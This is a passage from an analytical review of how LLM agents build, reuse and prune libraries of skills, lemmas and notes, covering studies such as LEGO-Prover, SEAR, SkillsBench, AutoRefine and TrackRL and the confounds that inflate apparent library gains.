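The follow-up also shows why researchers can't judge a library by accuracy alone. With GPT-4o on a fifth of the test set, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of problems, while Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system without a library, solved 23.1% with the same number of attempts. But no lemma in those runs appeared in more than one solution. The difference could instead come from LEGO-Prover doing much more work per attempt.

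Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a library is useful. With GPT-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover solved 25.8% of problems and Draft-Sketch-Prove 35.9%, but LEGO-Prover's lower score doesn't mean its stored lemmas were bad. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out that a weak model may fail to use an excellent library, while a strong one may ignore a useless library and solve the problems itself.

Comparing a system with and without its library isolates the library's effect only if nothing else changes. *LEGO-Prover*'s comparison removed the evolver along with the library, so the version without a library also lost a way to correct its mistakes. Giving each problem a separate library is a better test because it removes only the sharing between problems. Researchers also need to look at how the agent uses its stored entries. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues cite DynaSaur, a general-purpose agent whose developers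 reported record results on a benchmark but low reuse of its stored functions.

### Would other problems reward reuse more?

The audit and its follow-up cover only two systems, mostly with older models. o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, reused nothing either, but it solved only 20 problems in three runs. The logs also don't show whether the evolver used old lemmas to build new ones.

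The problems may have offered few opportunities for reuse. After looking through MATH, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tentatively concluded that its questions are too varied for shared functions to help much, and that standard Python packages already cover what they have in common. Many miniF2F problems are also easy enough to solve without a stored lemma. Minecraft tasks have more in common, because nearly every tool requires wood and many require iron. The low reuse in these mathematical systems therefore doesn't imply that Voyager rarely reused its programs.

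But reuse is possible in mathematics. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns lemmas from one set of problems and then tries to prove another set. Si, who worked on both audits, also worked on it. The system groups similar lemmas, replaces them with more general ones and deletes those it seldom uses, so each library stays below 100 entries.

| Area | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used on new problems | Total uses |
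|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 |

The use rate, meaning the share of lemmas that helped to prove at least one new problem, averages 58% across the three areas. All of this use is transfer between tasks, because the lemmas came from separate training problems. The results outside inequalities are less impressive under the audit's stricter definition, which requires a lemma to appear in two solutions. At most 8 number theory lemmas and 4 combinatorics lemmas can have met it.

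The system solved 55 of 154 inequality problems without a library, 61 with a method similar to LEGO-Prover's, and 104 with the full method. All three versions used the same model, so LEGO-Prover's low reuse was probably at least partly due to how it built and searched its library.

*Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found a similar contrast in scientific problems. Agents used most tools from earlier methods only once or twice, whereas a method that stored basic operations, such as unit conversions, produced many tools that they used ten or more times. Current models can also reuse skills hundreds of times, as *SEAR* (2026) found with robot-control programs, yet most of what they store still goes unused. This could be reasonable if saving an entry takes little effort and the occasional useful one saves a lot of it.

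## Does a library still help once extra attempts are accounted for?

LEGO-Prover's scores rose even though it hardly ever reused a lemma, so an agent can improve for reasons unrelated to its library. One common reason is extra attempts. If an agent has an independent 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 66% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.7³). If it also saves a program each time, its library grows along with its success rate, even though the library didn't cause the improvement.

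An agent with a library may do better only because it had more attempts (resampling), a larger budget, or a lucky result in a single run. *SEAR*, an October 2026 study of robot-control programs, controls for all three. On its hardest group of tasks, resampling without a library, by picking the best of three full-length runs, raised success by 15 percentage points over a single run. Only one of the five models gained more than that from having a library.

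### Three ways to spend the same time

In SEAR, a language model writes a Python program that controls a robot arm. The agent can use ready-made tools to find objects in camera images and move the arm, and it tests and revises its program in a simulator. When the time runs out, a separate judge runs the finished program from ten starting positions the agent has never seen. The language model takes no part in this test, so it can't correct the program's mistakes.

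The 330 simulated tasks fall into five groups. RoboLab, the hardest, has 105 tasks in cluttered scenes and uses a different simulator from the others. LIBERO-RIG has 18 household tasks in which the robot has a hidden fault, such as a moved camera or worn gripper pads.

The researchers compared three conditions:

- an agent that inherits the skills and written notes from all its earlier tasks, and adds to them;
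- an agent that starts every task with an empty library and gets the same amount of time;
- the best of three short attempts, each with an empty library and a third of the time, where the researchers keep the program that does best on a separate set of starting positions.

The full time is one hour per task, or two hours on RoboLab. The researchers usually ran the first two conditions three times per model, building a new library each time.

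### Longer effort and inheritance

Write L for the score with an inherited library, V for the score with an empty library, and B for the best of three short attempts. Then

L − B = (V − B) + (L − V)

The first bracket is the gain from one long session over three short ones, and the second is the gain from inheriting a library. The equation holds for any scores, but it shows that in a study without the middle condition, both gains would appear to come from the library.

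Take Kimi-k3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on RoboLab. It succeeded in 6.4% of tests with the best of three short attempts, 30.1% with one long session and 51.9% with a library. The total gain is 45.5 points, of which 23.7 come from longer effort and 21.8 from the library. The same calculation for three other models gives very different results:

| Model, on RoboLab | B | V | L | Longer effort (V − B) | Library (L − V) |
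|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 61.9% | 68.0% | +4.8 | +6.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 48.5% | 46.9% | 42.4% | −1.6 | −4.5 |
| Kimi-k3 | 6.4% | 30.1% | 51.9% | +23.7 | +21.8 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 21.1% | 18.3% | 20.3% | −2.8 | +2.0 |

A fifth model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, gained 4.1 points from its library on the 58 tasks it attempted before its provider retired it.

Whether one long session beats three short ones depends mostly on how soon the model first succeeds. When GPT-5.6-sol succeeded, it typically took 21 minutes, well within a 40-minute attempt, so it did slightly better with three tries. Kimi-k3 typically needed 88 minutes, and it submitted a program in only 10% of its short attempts, compared with 68% of its long ones. The researchers didn't tell the agents their time limit on RoboLab, so Kimi-k3 might have done better in the short attempts if it had known to submit something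 before time ran out.

The most lopsided result is on LIBERO-RIG, where Claude Opus 5 scored 30.6% with the best of three short attempts, 96.7% with one long session and 97.0% with a library. Letting the agent work for an hour without a restart accounts for all but 0.3 points of the 66-point gain between the first and last figures. Comparing only those two figures would wrongly credit the whole gain to self-improvement.

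The library term also leaves out the work of building the library. An agent with a library has already worked through 207 other tasks, for up to an hour each, before it reaches RoboLab. The agent with an empty library gets the same time on the current task but has nothing saved from earlier tasks. As with Voyager's exploration run, the time spent on the earlier tasks counts against the library only if those tasks had no other use.

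### Which agents gained

With five models and five groups of tasks, there are 25 pairs in which to compare an inherited library with an empty one. The average gain depends on how well the model does without a library:

| Success with an empty library | Pairs | Average gain from the library |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 8 | 0.9 points |
| 30 to 80% | 15 | 12.0 points |
| Below 30% | 2 | 3.0 points |

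The gain is small at the top because a model that already succeeds nine times in ten has little room to improve. A library can still save such a model time. After 30 minutes on LIBERO-RIG, Opus had reached 96% on the validation positions with a library and 75% without one, though it eventually reached the same level either way. Voyager's library also mainly saved time.

The researchers attribute the weakest models' results to their writing little worth saving and rarely using what they save. DeepSeek-v4-flash imported library code in only 20% of its RoboLab programs. A sixth model did so badly that its three libraries held 0, 2 and 6 skills after 47 tasks, and the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

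That explanation is plausible, but the figure of 3.0 points is weak evidence for it. It is the average of only two pairs, both on RoboLab, and Kimi-k3, at 30.1%, falls just outside the group. If the cut-off were 31%, Kimi-k3's gain of 21.8 points would raise the lowest group's average to 9.3. The middle group's figure is more reliable. Its largest gain, 46.6 points for Gemini-3.6-flash on LIBERO-RIG, comes from only two runs with very different results, but the average would still be 9.5 without that pair.

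### Reruns without a library

Some of an agent's failures are bad luck, and it would succeed on another run without learning anything. A later success on a failed task therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent has learned.

SEAR compared the effect of an inherited library with that of an extra attempt, using 276 combinations of a model and a task in which two runs with an empty library had failed from every starting position. A run with an inherited library had at least some success in 32.5% of these cases, and a third run with an empty library did in 22.5%. About two thirds of the apparent learning was therefore luck, and the library accounts for the remaining 10 percentage points.

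They did the same for 1,234 combinations in which the first two runs had some success. A run with a library beat the average of those two runs in 33.7% of cases and fell below it in 23.1%. For a third run without a library, the figures were 26.1% and 31.9%. The library therefore raised the chance of a better result by about 8 percentage points and lowered the chance of a worse one by about 9. These are differences in frequency, unlike the average gains in the table above, but they are good evidence that the library has a real effect across the whole set of tasks.

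Another sign of real learning is that Kimi-k3's library became more useful over the RoboLab sequence. Kimi-k3 did 26 points worse with the library than without it over the first seven steps, but 24 to 35 points better from step 28 on. Extra attempts can't easily explain this change, because the agents with and without a library had the same time on each task throughout.

### Swapping libraries

GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% on RoboLab without a library, which is in the range where libraries usually help, but its own library lowered its score to 42.4%. Scores varied little between runs, so the drop is probably not due to chance.

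To find out whether the model or the library was at fault, the researchers gave GPT-5.6-sol libraries written by other models. For each task, it received the library as it was just before the other model attempted that task.

| Library | GPT-5.6-sol on RoboLab |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Its own | 42.4% |
| Written by Kimi-k3 | 55.7% |
| Written by Claude Opus 5 | 60.6% |

The model, tasks and time were the same in each case, so GPT-5.6-sol can use a library well, and the problem was what it had saved in its own. That library consisted mostly of recipes for locating objects, with few checks on whether the gripper was holding anything. In the failures the researchers inspected, the model reused distances and thresholds from earlier tasks and kept adjusting them after they had failed in a new scene.

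With Opus's library, GPT-5.6-sol did almost as well as Opus did without one (61.9%). Kimi-k3 scored only 30.1% by itself, but its library still raised GPT-5.6-sol's score by 8.8 points, so the benefit doesn't seem to come only from knowledge transferred from a stronger model. A model's success rate is apparently a poor guide to how useful its library will be to other models.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of these gains. First, the researchers took each borrowed library from a single selected run, so a different Opus library might help less. Second, Opus read exact object shapes from the simulator's scene files in 1,533 of 1,743 RoboLab runs. The rules allowed this, but a physical robot can't do it. GPT-5.6-sol may have inherited some shortcuts of this kind.

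### What the use counts measure

On the first half of RoboLab, Opus's programs imported 202 different skills a total of 660 times across its three libraries. A program that imports a skill loads the stored code instead of containing its own version. Skills enter the library when a task is finished, so an import normally means reuse in a later task. The LEGO-Prover audit's count leaves out the first use of each skill, which would make the total 458 reuses.

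Each skill is imported 3.3 times on average, but the most-used tenth of skills accounts for 40 to 68% of all uses. At 40%, 20 of the 202 skills would have about 13 imports each and the other 182 about two each.

The 202 figure also excludes every skill that no program imported. Each library held 306 to 322 skills on RoboLab, and finished programs imported 16 to 21% of a library's modules, which would be roughly 50 to 70 skills. The median program imported five.

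Some of the unused skills are old drafts. In each library, newer versions had replaced 96 to 133 skills. If no finished program used the old versions, the use rate among current skills would be closer to 30%.

Import counts also miss uses of a library that don't involve importing code, such as following a written note. Between 83 and 93% of Opus's programs contained names from inherited notes that did not appear in the matching programs written without a library. DeepSeek-v4-flash never reused more than half of its skills, and it imported library code in about a third of its programs on LIBERO-PRO, a set of 160 modified household tasks. Yet its library raised its score there by 18 points, the largest gain of any model on those tasks. Copied text doesn't seem to explain the gain either, since the programs that copied the most from inherited notes scored lower than those that copied nothing.

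To see whether imported skills helped, the researchers calculated each skill's "lift", which is how much more often programs that import it succeed than programs that don't. Lift was positive for 38 of the 42 Opus skills with at least three uses. That is encouraging, but lift is only a correlation, so it doesn't show how much importing a skill raises the success rate.

### Which skills carried over

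The skills that models reused from the earlier simulator in RoboLab were general ones for moving the arm and gripping objects. Opus reused twelve such skills, and 52% of its RoboLab programs used at least one of them. Kimi-k3 reused fourteen, and 42% of its programs used at least one. GPT-5.6-sol imported an earlier skill only three times, and the other two models never did. Opus and Kimi-k3 also gained the most from their own libraries on RoboLab, and theirs were the two libraries that helped GPT-5.6-sol.

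In one household task, the bowl was wider than the gripper, so Opus wrote a skill for pinching it by the rim, and 66 later programs imported that skill. In another case, Kimi-k3 had to put a toy cube and a banana into a bowl. Without a library, its program turned the gripper to match the banana's estimated position, but the fingers landed on top of the banana and all ten tests failed. With a library, the program used a skill from an earlier banana task to find the banana's long axis and pinch across it, and all ten tests succeeded.

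Solutions to whole tasks did not carry over in this way. In a further experiment, an Opus agent practised in a series of RoboLab scenes without knowing what tasks it would face, and gradually built one general program. The researchers froze the program at four points and tested each version on the same tasks. In twelve scenes where the agent had never practised, success rose from 5.8% to 22.5%. By the end, the program averaged 52% success on tasks in new scenes that needed only routines it had already got working elsewhere, but 1% on tasks that needed a new routine, such as taking an object out of a container.

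This was a single run, but the gap is very large. Voyager's new-world test had covered only familiar steps, and a library seems to help much less with steps the agent has never mastered.

### How one mistake spread

Libraries also preserve mistakes, because SEAR doesn't require the agent to recheck saved lessons. In the clearest example, another Opus run without given tasks, the agent had no judge, so it wrote its own program to detect whether it had put an object in the right place.

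The detector was tuned on sixteen practice episodes, only three of which were failures, and in all three the object happened not to move. The tuning data therefore included no case in which an object moved but ended up in the wrong place, which is presumably why the detector was so bad at identifying such failures. It reported success in 699 later episodes and was wrong in 91% of them.

The agent also used the detector to decide when to stop, so in 637 episodes it never tried to grasp the object again. It then saved the detector's result in its notes as a fact, which carried over to every later session. The run scored 4.6% overall. Two other runs with the same set-up but without this detector scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

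A comparison of three runs can't prove that the detector caused the whole difference, but the mechanism is clear enough. Voyager's critic also made mistakes, but here the agent saved the faulty critic itself. That does more damage than saving a bad program, which spoils only the tasks that call it, because a bad test of success affects everything the agent learns afterwards.

Smaller errors of this kind occurred on physical robots. In a task with paper cups, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used a rule inherited from an earlier block-pushing task. The rule kept one arm at least 20 centimetres from the other when parked, although the robot's safety system required only 12. The agent never tested the rule, which caused one of the finished program's three failures.

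### Skills written before any attempt

SEAR's agents save skills after working on a task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that agents write beforehand. The benchmark has 87 professional tasks, such as identifying flood risks from river data or analysing financial filings, each with an automatic test. Most of the tasks take a human specialist more than an hour. Contributors supplied curated skills for each kind of task, drawing on public collections or their own experience.

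Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. In three of them, the researchers also had the agents write their own skills:

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
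| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points, compared with 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark.

This does not test learning from experience. The agent that wrote the skills could inspect the task and its files, but its prompt included the instruction "Do not solve the task directly." A fresh session then attempted the task with the finished skills. The writing agent had no failures to learn from and could not tell whether its advice worked, so its skills could contain little beyond what the model already knew or could find in the files.

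Li and colleagues examined twelve attempts chosen for their extreme results. In ten of them, the agent never opened or mentioned the self-written skills. In another case, the writer used up the session before the task was done. It had produced a correct file but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task.

When agents did read their skills, they sometimes followed them even when they were wrong. One skill included a confident claim that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres and multiplied the result accordingly, and both attempts that used it gave an answer wrong by a factor of a thousand. The researchers later changed that test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the example is slightly unfair. The most successful self-written skill listed the exact faults in one program and the order in which to fix them, which is useless for any other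 task.

These findings don't fully explain the drop. An unopened skill should not change the score, yet the two agents that mostly ignored their skills each lost more than 11 points. Missing runs could account for about 3 points at most. Something else in the two-session set-up probably also lowered their scores, so I would not use the size of the drop to judge how bad the skills were.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report milder results in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*. They had six models use five methods to write skills from software repositories and long documents, then gave the skills to one fixed agent. On the repository tasks, the agent succeeded 13.8% of the time without skills and between 10.8% and 14.4% with them, depending on the method. On the document tasks, the rates were 23.4% without skills and between 21.4% and 25.0% with them. Skills written without practice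 on the task seem to give roughly no benefit on average.

### Skills refined through practice

Practice changes the result considerably. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 83 of the SkillsBench tasks and gave each a training version and a separate test version. Four agents first attempt the training version with different strategies. The system compares their successes with their failures, writes a skill, and revises it based on what goes wrong when four new agents use it. A separate session checks that the skill contains no answers copied from the training version. Five new agents then attempt the test version.

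| Skill | Average success on the test version |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9% |
| Written by an agent with access to the training version | 33.9% |
| Human-written | 43.6% |
| Refined, one round of practice | 48.2% |
| Refined, two rounds of practice | 56.9% |

Resampling alone can't produce this pattern, because each figure is an average over attempts at the test version, not the best of several. A larger budget doesn't explain it either, since the method in the second row costs $6.97 per task, while two rounds of practice cost $3.92.

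The comparison with that method is still uneven, because Zhang and colleagues didn't run their system on 20 tasks that the agent already solved reliably. They carried over a success rate of about 89% for those tasks instead. The rival method did write skills for easy tasks, and its success rate on those tasks was only 45%. That difference could account for nearly half of the 23-point gap between the two methods. Leaving easy tasks alone is a sensible policy, but the gain from it doesn't measure the quality of the skills.

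The problem with reruns described above also affects a result on 23 tasks where the agent had never succeeded, with or without a human-written skill. Refined skills raised success on these tasks from zero to 40%, but some of the earlier failures were probably bad luck, and the rival method reached 25% on the same tasks.

The comparison with human-written skills favoured the refined ones. People wrote their skills for a general class of problems without seeing the benchmark, whereas the system practised on a task closely related to each test task and could consult the related task's tests and model solutions. Even so, the refined skills scored higher on only 24 tasks, lower on 21 and the same on 38. Their average was higher because they won by larger margins than they lost by.

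That lead disappeared when Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Skill∞* on the same 83 tasks with GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model. Human-written skills scored 56.4% and SkillEvolver's scored 54.5%. The paper's own method scored highest, at 60.7%.

The main new idea in *Skill∞* is to improve the instructions for writing skills. These instructions are also a skill, which covers how to diagnose a failure, propose a revision and decide when to stop. The agent first uses them on several practice jobs, measures how much the resulting skills improve, and rewrites the instructions accordingly. It then applies the final version to all the tasks. Without the practice stage, the score was 55.9%, about the same as with human-written skills.

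Neither system builds a library in SEAR's sense. Zhang and colleagues make one skill per task and leave reuse across tasks for future work. Tao and colleagues also refine a separate skill for each task, so only the instructions pass from one task to another. Those instructions added 4.8 points, a modest gain given that repeated runs in SEAR often differed by as much.

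## What happens as a library grows?

Opus's robot-control libraries in SEAR each held more than 300 skills, but its finished programs imported only about a fifth of them. The unused skills matter because the agent has to search its library, and each new entry is another one it can retrieve by mistake.

A library can therefore grow while the agent stays the same or gets worse. Designers now often limit growth by testing new entries and deleting old ones. Whether deletion helps depends largely on how well they measure each entry's benefit.

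### How extra entries do harm

As a library grows, similar entries can keep the one an agent needs out of the prompt. Suppose an agent needs one particular entry, and the scaffold retrieves the three best matches. If every other entry has an independent 1% chance of matching the task better than the right one, the agent gets the right entry 92% of the time with 100 other entries, 42% with 300, and 12% with 500. Entries on unrelated subjects are much less likely to displace the right one because they rarely match better.

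Li finds that retrieval can degrade as a library grows if the scaffold searches all the entries as one flat list. The system in *Selm* reduces competition between entries by searching only general skills and skills for the current task's category.

A scaffold could load every entry instead of searching, but this takes up context. Even the short summaries in the Agent Skills format, at 50 tokens each, would take up 5,000 tokens for 100 skills. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest public collections hold about 100,000 skills. Summaries for that many would take up five million tokens, five times the context window of Claude Fable 5.1.

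Old entries can also mislead an agent, as with the outdated household commands in ALFWorld and the faulty success detector that SEAR's agent passed on to later sessions.

### Same model, same tests, different libraries

*AutoRefine* (Qiu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tracked three agents' libraries as they grew or changed. The agents all used GPT-5.6-terra without further training and worked through the same 180 travel-planning tasks in the same order. After every 20 tasks, the researchers froze each library and tested its agent on a fixed set of other trips.

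The agents differed in what they saved. AgentFactory stores past solutions as subagents, which are programs that carry out part of a task in their own loop. SkillOpt keeps a single skill and rewrites it. AutoRefine, the researchers' own system, stores short rules, skills and subagents, and tests each candidate before saving it.

AutoRefine first checks that a candidate entry works as described. It then reruns the failed tasks that prompted the entry, along with similar tasks that the agent had solved. It admits the entry only if the overall result on the failed tasks improves and none of the solved tasks gets a worse result.

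| Tasks completed | AgentFactory: entries | AgentFactory: success | SkillOpt: success | AutoRefine: entries | AutoRefine: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34% | 34% | 0 | 34% |
| 20 | 3 | 17% | 58% | 5 | 65% |
| 60 | 5 | 20% | 64% | 12 | 90% |
| 120 | 8 | 18% | 75% | 16 | 91% |
| 180 | 15 | 14% | 69% | 15 | 89% |

AgentFactory and AutoRefine both ended with 15 entries, but AgentFactory's agent did much worse than with an empty library, while AutoRefine's did much better. The use rate, which is the share of stored entries that the agent invoked during the test, doesn't explain the difference. It was 86% for AgentFactory and 96% for AutoRefine, so both agents used most of their libraries.

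The number of entries doesn't explain AgentFactory's failure either. Its success rate halved when it added its first three entries, then stayed between 14% and 23% as the library grew to 15. AutoRefine made nearly all its progress with its first 12 entries. In these small libraries, the entries' content mattered far more than their number. Isolating the effect of size would require adding irrelevant or nearly identical entries, preferably hundreds, to a library that already works.

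AutoRefine also stores different kinds of entry from AgentFactory, so this comparison doesn't show how much its admission test helped. To measure that, the researchers ran an ablation in which they built AutoRefine's library from 45 other trips and tested the agent on the 180 used for practice in the first experiment. The agent succeeded on 80.6% of those 180 trips with the full admission test, 64.4% when the same candidates were filtered without the reruns, and 34.4% with no library. The library helped a lot even without the reruns, but they added another 16 percentage points.

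The library in that experiment held nine rules, three skills and three subagents. Removing all nine rules lowered success by 1.1 points, which could easily be chance, while removing the three skills lowered it by 20 points. The rules made up most of the library but therefore contributed little overall, although they may have helped on the hardest trips.

AutoRefine keeps its library small through a strict admission rule rather than by pruning. The testing this requires takes a lot of computation. On spreadsheet tasks, AutoRefine used 9.4 million tokens to build its library and succeeded 73.6% of the time, while SkillOpt used 3.3 million tokens and succeeded 67.5% of the time.

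### A maintenance cycle

An admission test can't show whether an entry will remain useful. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents TrackRL, which keeps testing skills after admitting them. TrackRL also trains the model's weights at the same time, so its results don't show what a library adds to a fixed model. Its method for measuring each skill's benefit would work with a fixed model too.

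After failed attempts, another model writes candidate skills. The scaffold rejects a candidate if its embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.90 or more with that of an existing skill or one removed earlier as harmful. It admits the others on trial and can't delete them until it has made at least ten comparisons.

To make these comparisons, the agent attempts each training task eight times. For each skill that retrieval selects, the scaffold in effect tosses a coin before each attempt to decide whether to show it to the model. (It also reserves some attempts in which it withholds the skills.) The skill's benefit on that task is

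u = success rate with the skill − success rate without it

The scaffold averages this over many tasks, giving more weight to recent comparisons and to those with more attempts on both sides. Because each comparison uses a single task, a skill can't look good merely because retrieval selects it for easy tasks. The separate coin tosses also prevent a useless skill from getting credit for the effect of a useful one retrieved alongside it.

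*Selm*'s measure is simpler and easier to fool. It scores a skill by a running average of the agent's results on tasks for which retrieval selected it:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × latest average result

where α controls how quickly the score changes. Suppose a useless skill comes up only on easy tasks that the agent completes 90% of the time anyway. Its score will approach 0.9. Another skill raises success on hard tasks from 10% to 40%, but its score will approach only 0.4. A rule that retires skills scoring below 0.5 would keep the useless one and remove the useful one. *Selm* does test each revised library on held-out tasks before accepting it, which may catch some of these mistakes.

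Duplicates make a program's benefit harder to measure, because removing one of two copies changes nothing. Randomly selecting which copies to include gives a better estimate. Suppose a program raises success from 10% to 90%, the library holds two copies, and the scaffold includes each copy independently with a 50% chance. When the first copy is included, the agent succeeds 90% of the time. When it is left out, the agent still has the second copy half the time, so it succeeds 50% of the time on average. The first copy therefore appears to add 40 points, half the program's real benefit of 80.

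Merging the copies would solve the problem and free a place among the retrieved skills. Li lists merging as one of ten basic operations on skill libraries. TrackRL instead tries to keep near-duplicates out of the library, and DreamProver replaced groups of similar lemmas with more general ones.

TrackRL has three ways to delete a skill after its trial:

- It removes a skill as harmful if its estimated benefit is more than two standard errors below zero.
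- It retires a skill for a whole task if the skill has no positive benefit and the model reliably succeeds without it. If the model later starts failing again, a similar skill can return.
- When either of its two collections, one for whole tasks and one for single steps, exceeds 300 skills, it deletes the lowest-scoring skills that have finished their trial and show no positive benefit. If there are none, the collection can exceed the limit.

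Most deletions in the run that Zhu and colleagues examined were made to keep the library within its size limit, rather than because of evidence of harm or redundancy.

### Why measuring benefit takes so long

If an agent attempts a task four times with a skill and four times without it, and succeeds about half the time, the standard error of one comparison is 35 percentage points. Averaging ten such comparisons reduces it to 11 points. A skill that lowers the success rate by 11 points would need about 40 comparisons before the scaffold could remove it as harmful. TrackRL removed one skill with an estimated effect of this size at step 91 of a 160-step run. It kept another that, based on 310 comparisons, added an estimated 7 points.

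A growing library slows this process down. TrackRL trains on 16 tasks per step and selects up to three whole-task skills for each, which allows about 48 comparisons. It can also admit up to five new whole-task skills per step, which together need 50 comparisons to finish their trials. At that rate, the scaffold would fall behind even if it never retested an older skill. Zhu and colleagues found that skills still on trial did accumulate and push the library over its limit.

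A scaffold can admit fewer candidates, run more tests, or delete skills sooner, although deleting sooner will cause more mistakes. If it does none of these, collecting skills faster mostly adds skills of unknown value to the library.

### Growth, pruning and retirement compared

Zhu and colleagues compared TrackRL with SkillRL, which never removes skills, and D2Skill, which prunes its library periodically. D2Skill measures the combined benefit of all the skills it retrieves for a task, so weak skills can share the credit for a success.

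The three libraries grew at similar rates at first. SkillRL's then kept growing, D2Skill's rose and fell, and TrackRL's levelled off near its limit. All three systems trained the same small model on ALFWorld's household tasks. In the table, Luna and Flash are the models that wrote the skills, and "after demonstrations" means the small model had already learnt from examples of the tasks.

| Method | Luna | Flash | Luna, after demonstrations |
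|---|---|---|---|
| Training without a library | 58.6% | 58.6% | 93.6% |
| Continuous growth (SkillRL) | 62.1% | 11.7% | 91.4% |
| Periodic pruning (D2Skill) | 57.0% | 66.4% | 96.9% |
| Evidence-based retirement (TrackRL) | 78.1% | 68.8% | 98.4% |

TrackRL did best each time, but pruning alone didn't reliably beat continuous growth. With skills from Luna, D2Skill scored below both SkillRL and training without a library. Each score comes from about 130 games, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 4 points, not counting differences between training runs. TrackRL's narrow lead over D2Skill in the last two columns could be due to chance.

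SkillRL's collapse to 11.7% was probably caused mainly by its training, not by the size of its library. Without the library, the trained model still scored only 20.3%, about the same as before training.

Removing one part of TrackRL at a time gives a cleaner comparison. When the scaffold kept every skill it admitted, success with the library fell from 78.1% to 71.9%, a difference only slightly larger than its standard error. Success without the library fell much more, from 72.7% to 53.1%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that keeping every skill left the model dependent on them.

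The version that kept everything also gained more from its library, 18.8 points compared with 5.4 for the full system. For a model whose weights change, a large gain from the library can therefore mean the model has learnt less.

In another version, the scaffold could still delete skills, but it measured the combined benefit of skills retrieved together. Success with the library fell to 61.7%, ten points below the version that never deleted anything but measured each skill separately. Deleting skills on poor evidence may therefore be worse than keeping them all. The difference could also come from retrieval, because TrackRL uses the same measurements to rank skills. Either way, measuring each skill well seems to have mattered more than deleting skills.

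### From 63 skills to 11

*SkillFlow* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the skill-discovery benchmark of the same name, describes a system that creates many skills and quickly deletes most of them. A trained supervisor model chooses short written tips from the library and directs a second model whose weights stay fixed. One surviving tip is to search before answering a factual question.

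The training method aims to make the supervisor choose each course of action with a probability proportional to its reward. The "flow" at any point in a task is the total reward of all the endings the agent can still reach. A tip's score is based on the average estimated flow at the points where the agent uses it. When training stalls, the scaffold revises the library. It writes new tips by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, rewrites inconsistent tips, and deletes tips that keep scoring below the library's average.

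In one representative run, the library changed as follows:

| Training step | Tips in the library | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | First tips |
| 50 | 22 | First peak |
| 55 | 8 | After deleting 14 |
| 130 | 18 | Second peak |
| 137 | 10 | After deleting 8 |
| 250 | 11 | End of training |

The system created about 63 tips and kept 11 of them. Over the same run, its average reward rose from 0.55 to 0.85. The library was slightly smaller at the end than at step 60, when the reward was 0.76, so the number of tips doesn't track this improvement.

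The run also doesn't show that deleting tips caused the improvement. By step 15, before the system had any tips, the reward had already risen to 0.65 because the supervisor was learning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that creating many tips and then pruning them works better than steady growth, but they don't compare this run with an unpruned one. In separate ablations, performance fell when they removed any of the three signals that guide changes to the library, which supports their way of choosing changes more than it supports pruning in general.

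The system had little time to judge the newest tips before the first large deletion. It made 28 attempts per training step, or 140 between steps 50 and 55. A tip that applies to 1% of attempts has about a one-in-four chance of applying to none of them. Each tip is also scored against the library's average, so unless all the scores are equal, some tips will fall below it even if every tip helps. TrackRL compares performance with and without each skill, which takes longer but measures the skill's benefit more directly.

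### When the model no longer needs a skill

A better model can make a skill redundant even if the skill still works. Suppose a smelting program raises success on iron tasks from 10% to 90%. If a new model succeeds 90% of the time without the program, the program no longer raises the success rate. By the earlier saving rule, it is now a net burden unless it saves enough steps to make up for the extra searching it adds.

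Training can have the same effect on a single model. TrackRL retired one skill at step 39, after the model's estimated success rate without it had risen from 50% to 97%.

A skill can add nothing without being redundant in this sense. Wang and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which an agent attempted tasks with and without each of 49 public software-engineering skills. For 39 of the skills, the pass rate didn't change. With 24 of these, the agent passed every test either way, so the model apparently already had the ability. With the other 15, the pass rate stayed below 100%, which the researchers who ran the study attributed to deeper gaps in what the model could do.

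Wang and colleagues call a skill internalized if the model succeeds with or without it, and uncovered if the model fails either way. They argue that a public collection should retire an internalized skill for that model, but repair an uncovered one or keep it for other models. Rules based only on a skill's gain treat the two cases alike because the true gain is zero in both. Running the same task more often makes the estimate of the gain more precise, but doesn't help distinguish them.

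One proposal is to retire a skill when the model scores at least 80% without it. A high score might only mean that the task was too easy, so the proposal also requires that some other model does better on the task with the skill than without it. Only 53% of the scores at or above 80% passed this check.

To compare the rules, they wrote tasks for skills from a public collection and ran four models on them. They defined a skill as uncovered if the model scores below 40% for it. For their main test model, Qwen3.6-27B, a rule that retires skills with a gain or loss under 10 points removed 57.5% of the uncovered skills. The proposed rule removed none, but the definition guaranteed that result. A fairer test used one task to classify each skill and another to decide whether to retire it. In that test, the rule based on gain removed 45% of the uncovered skills, and the proposed rule removed 14%.

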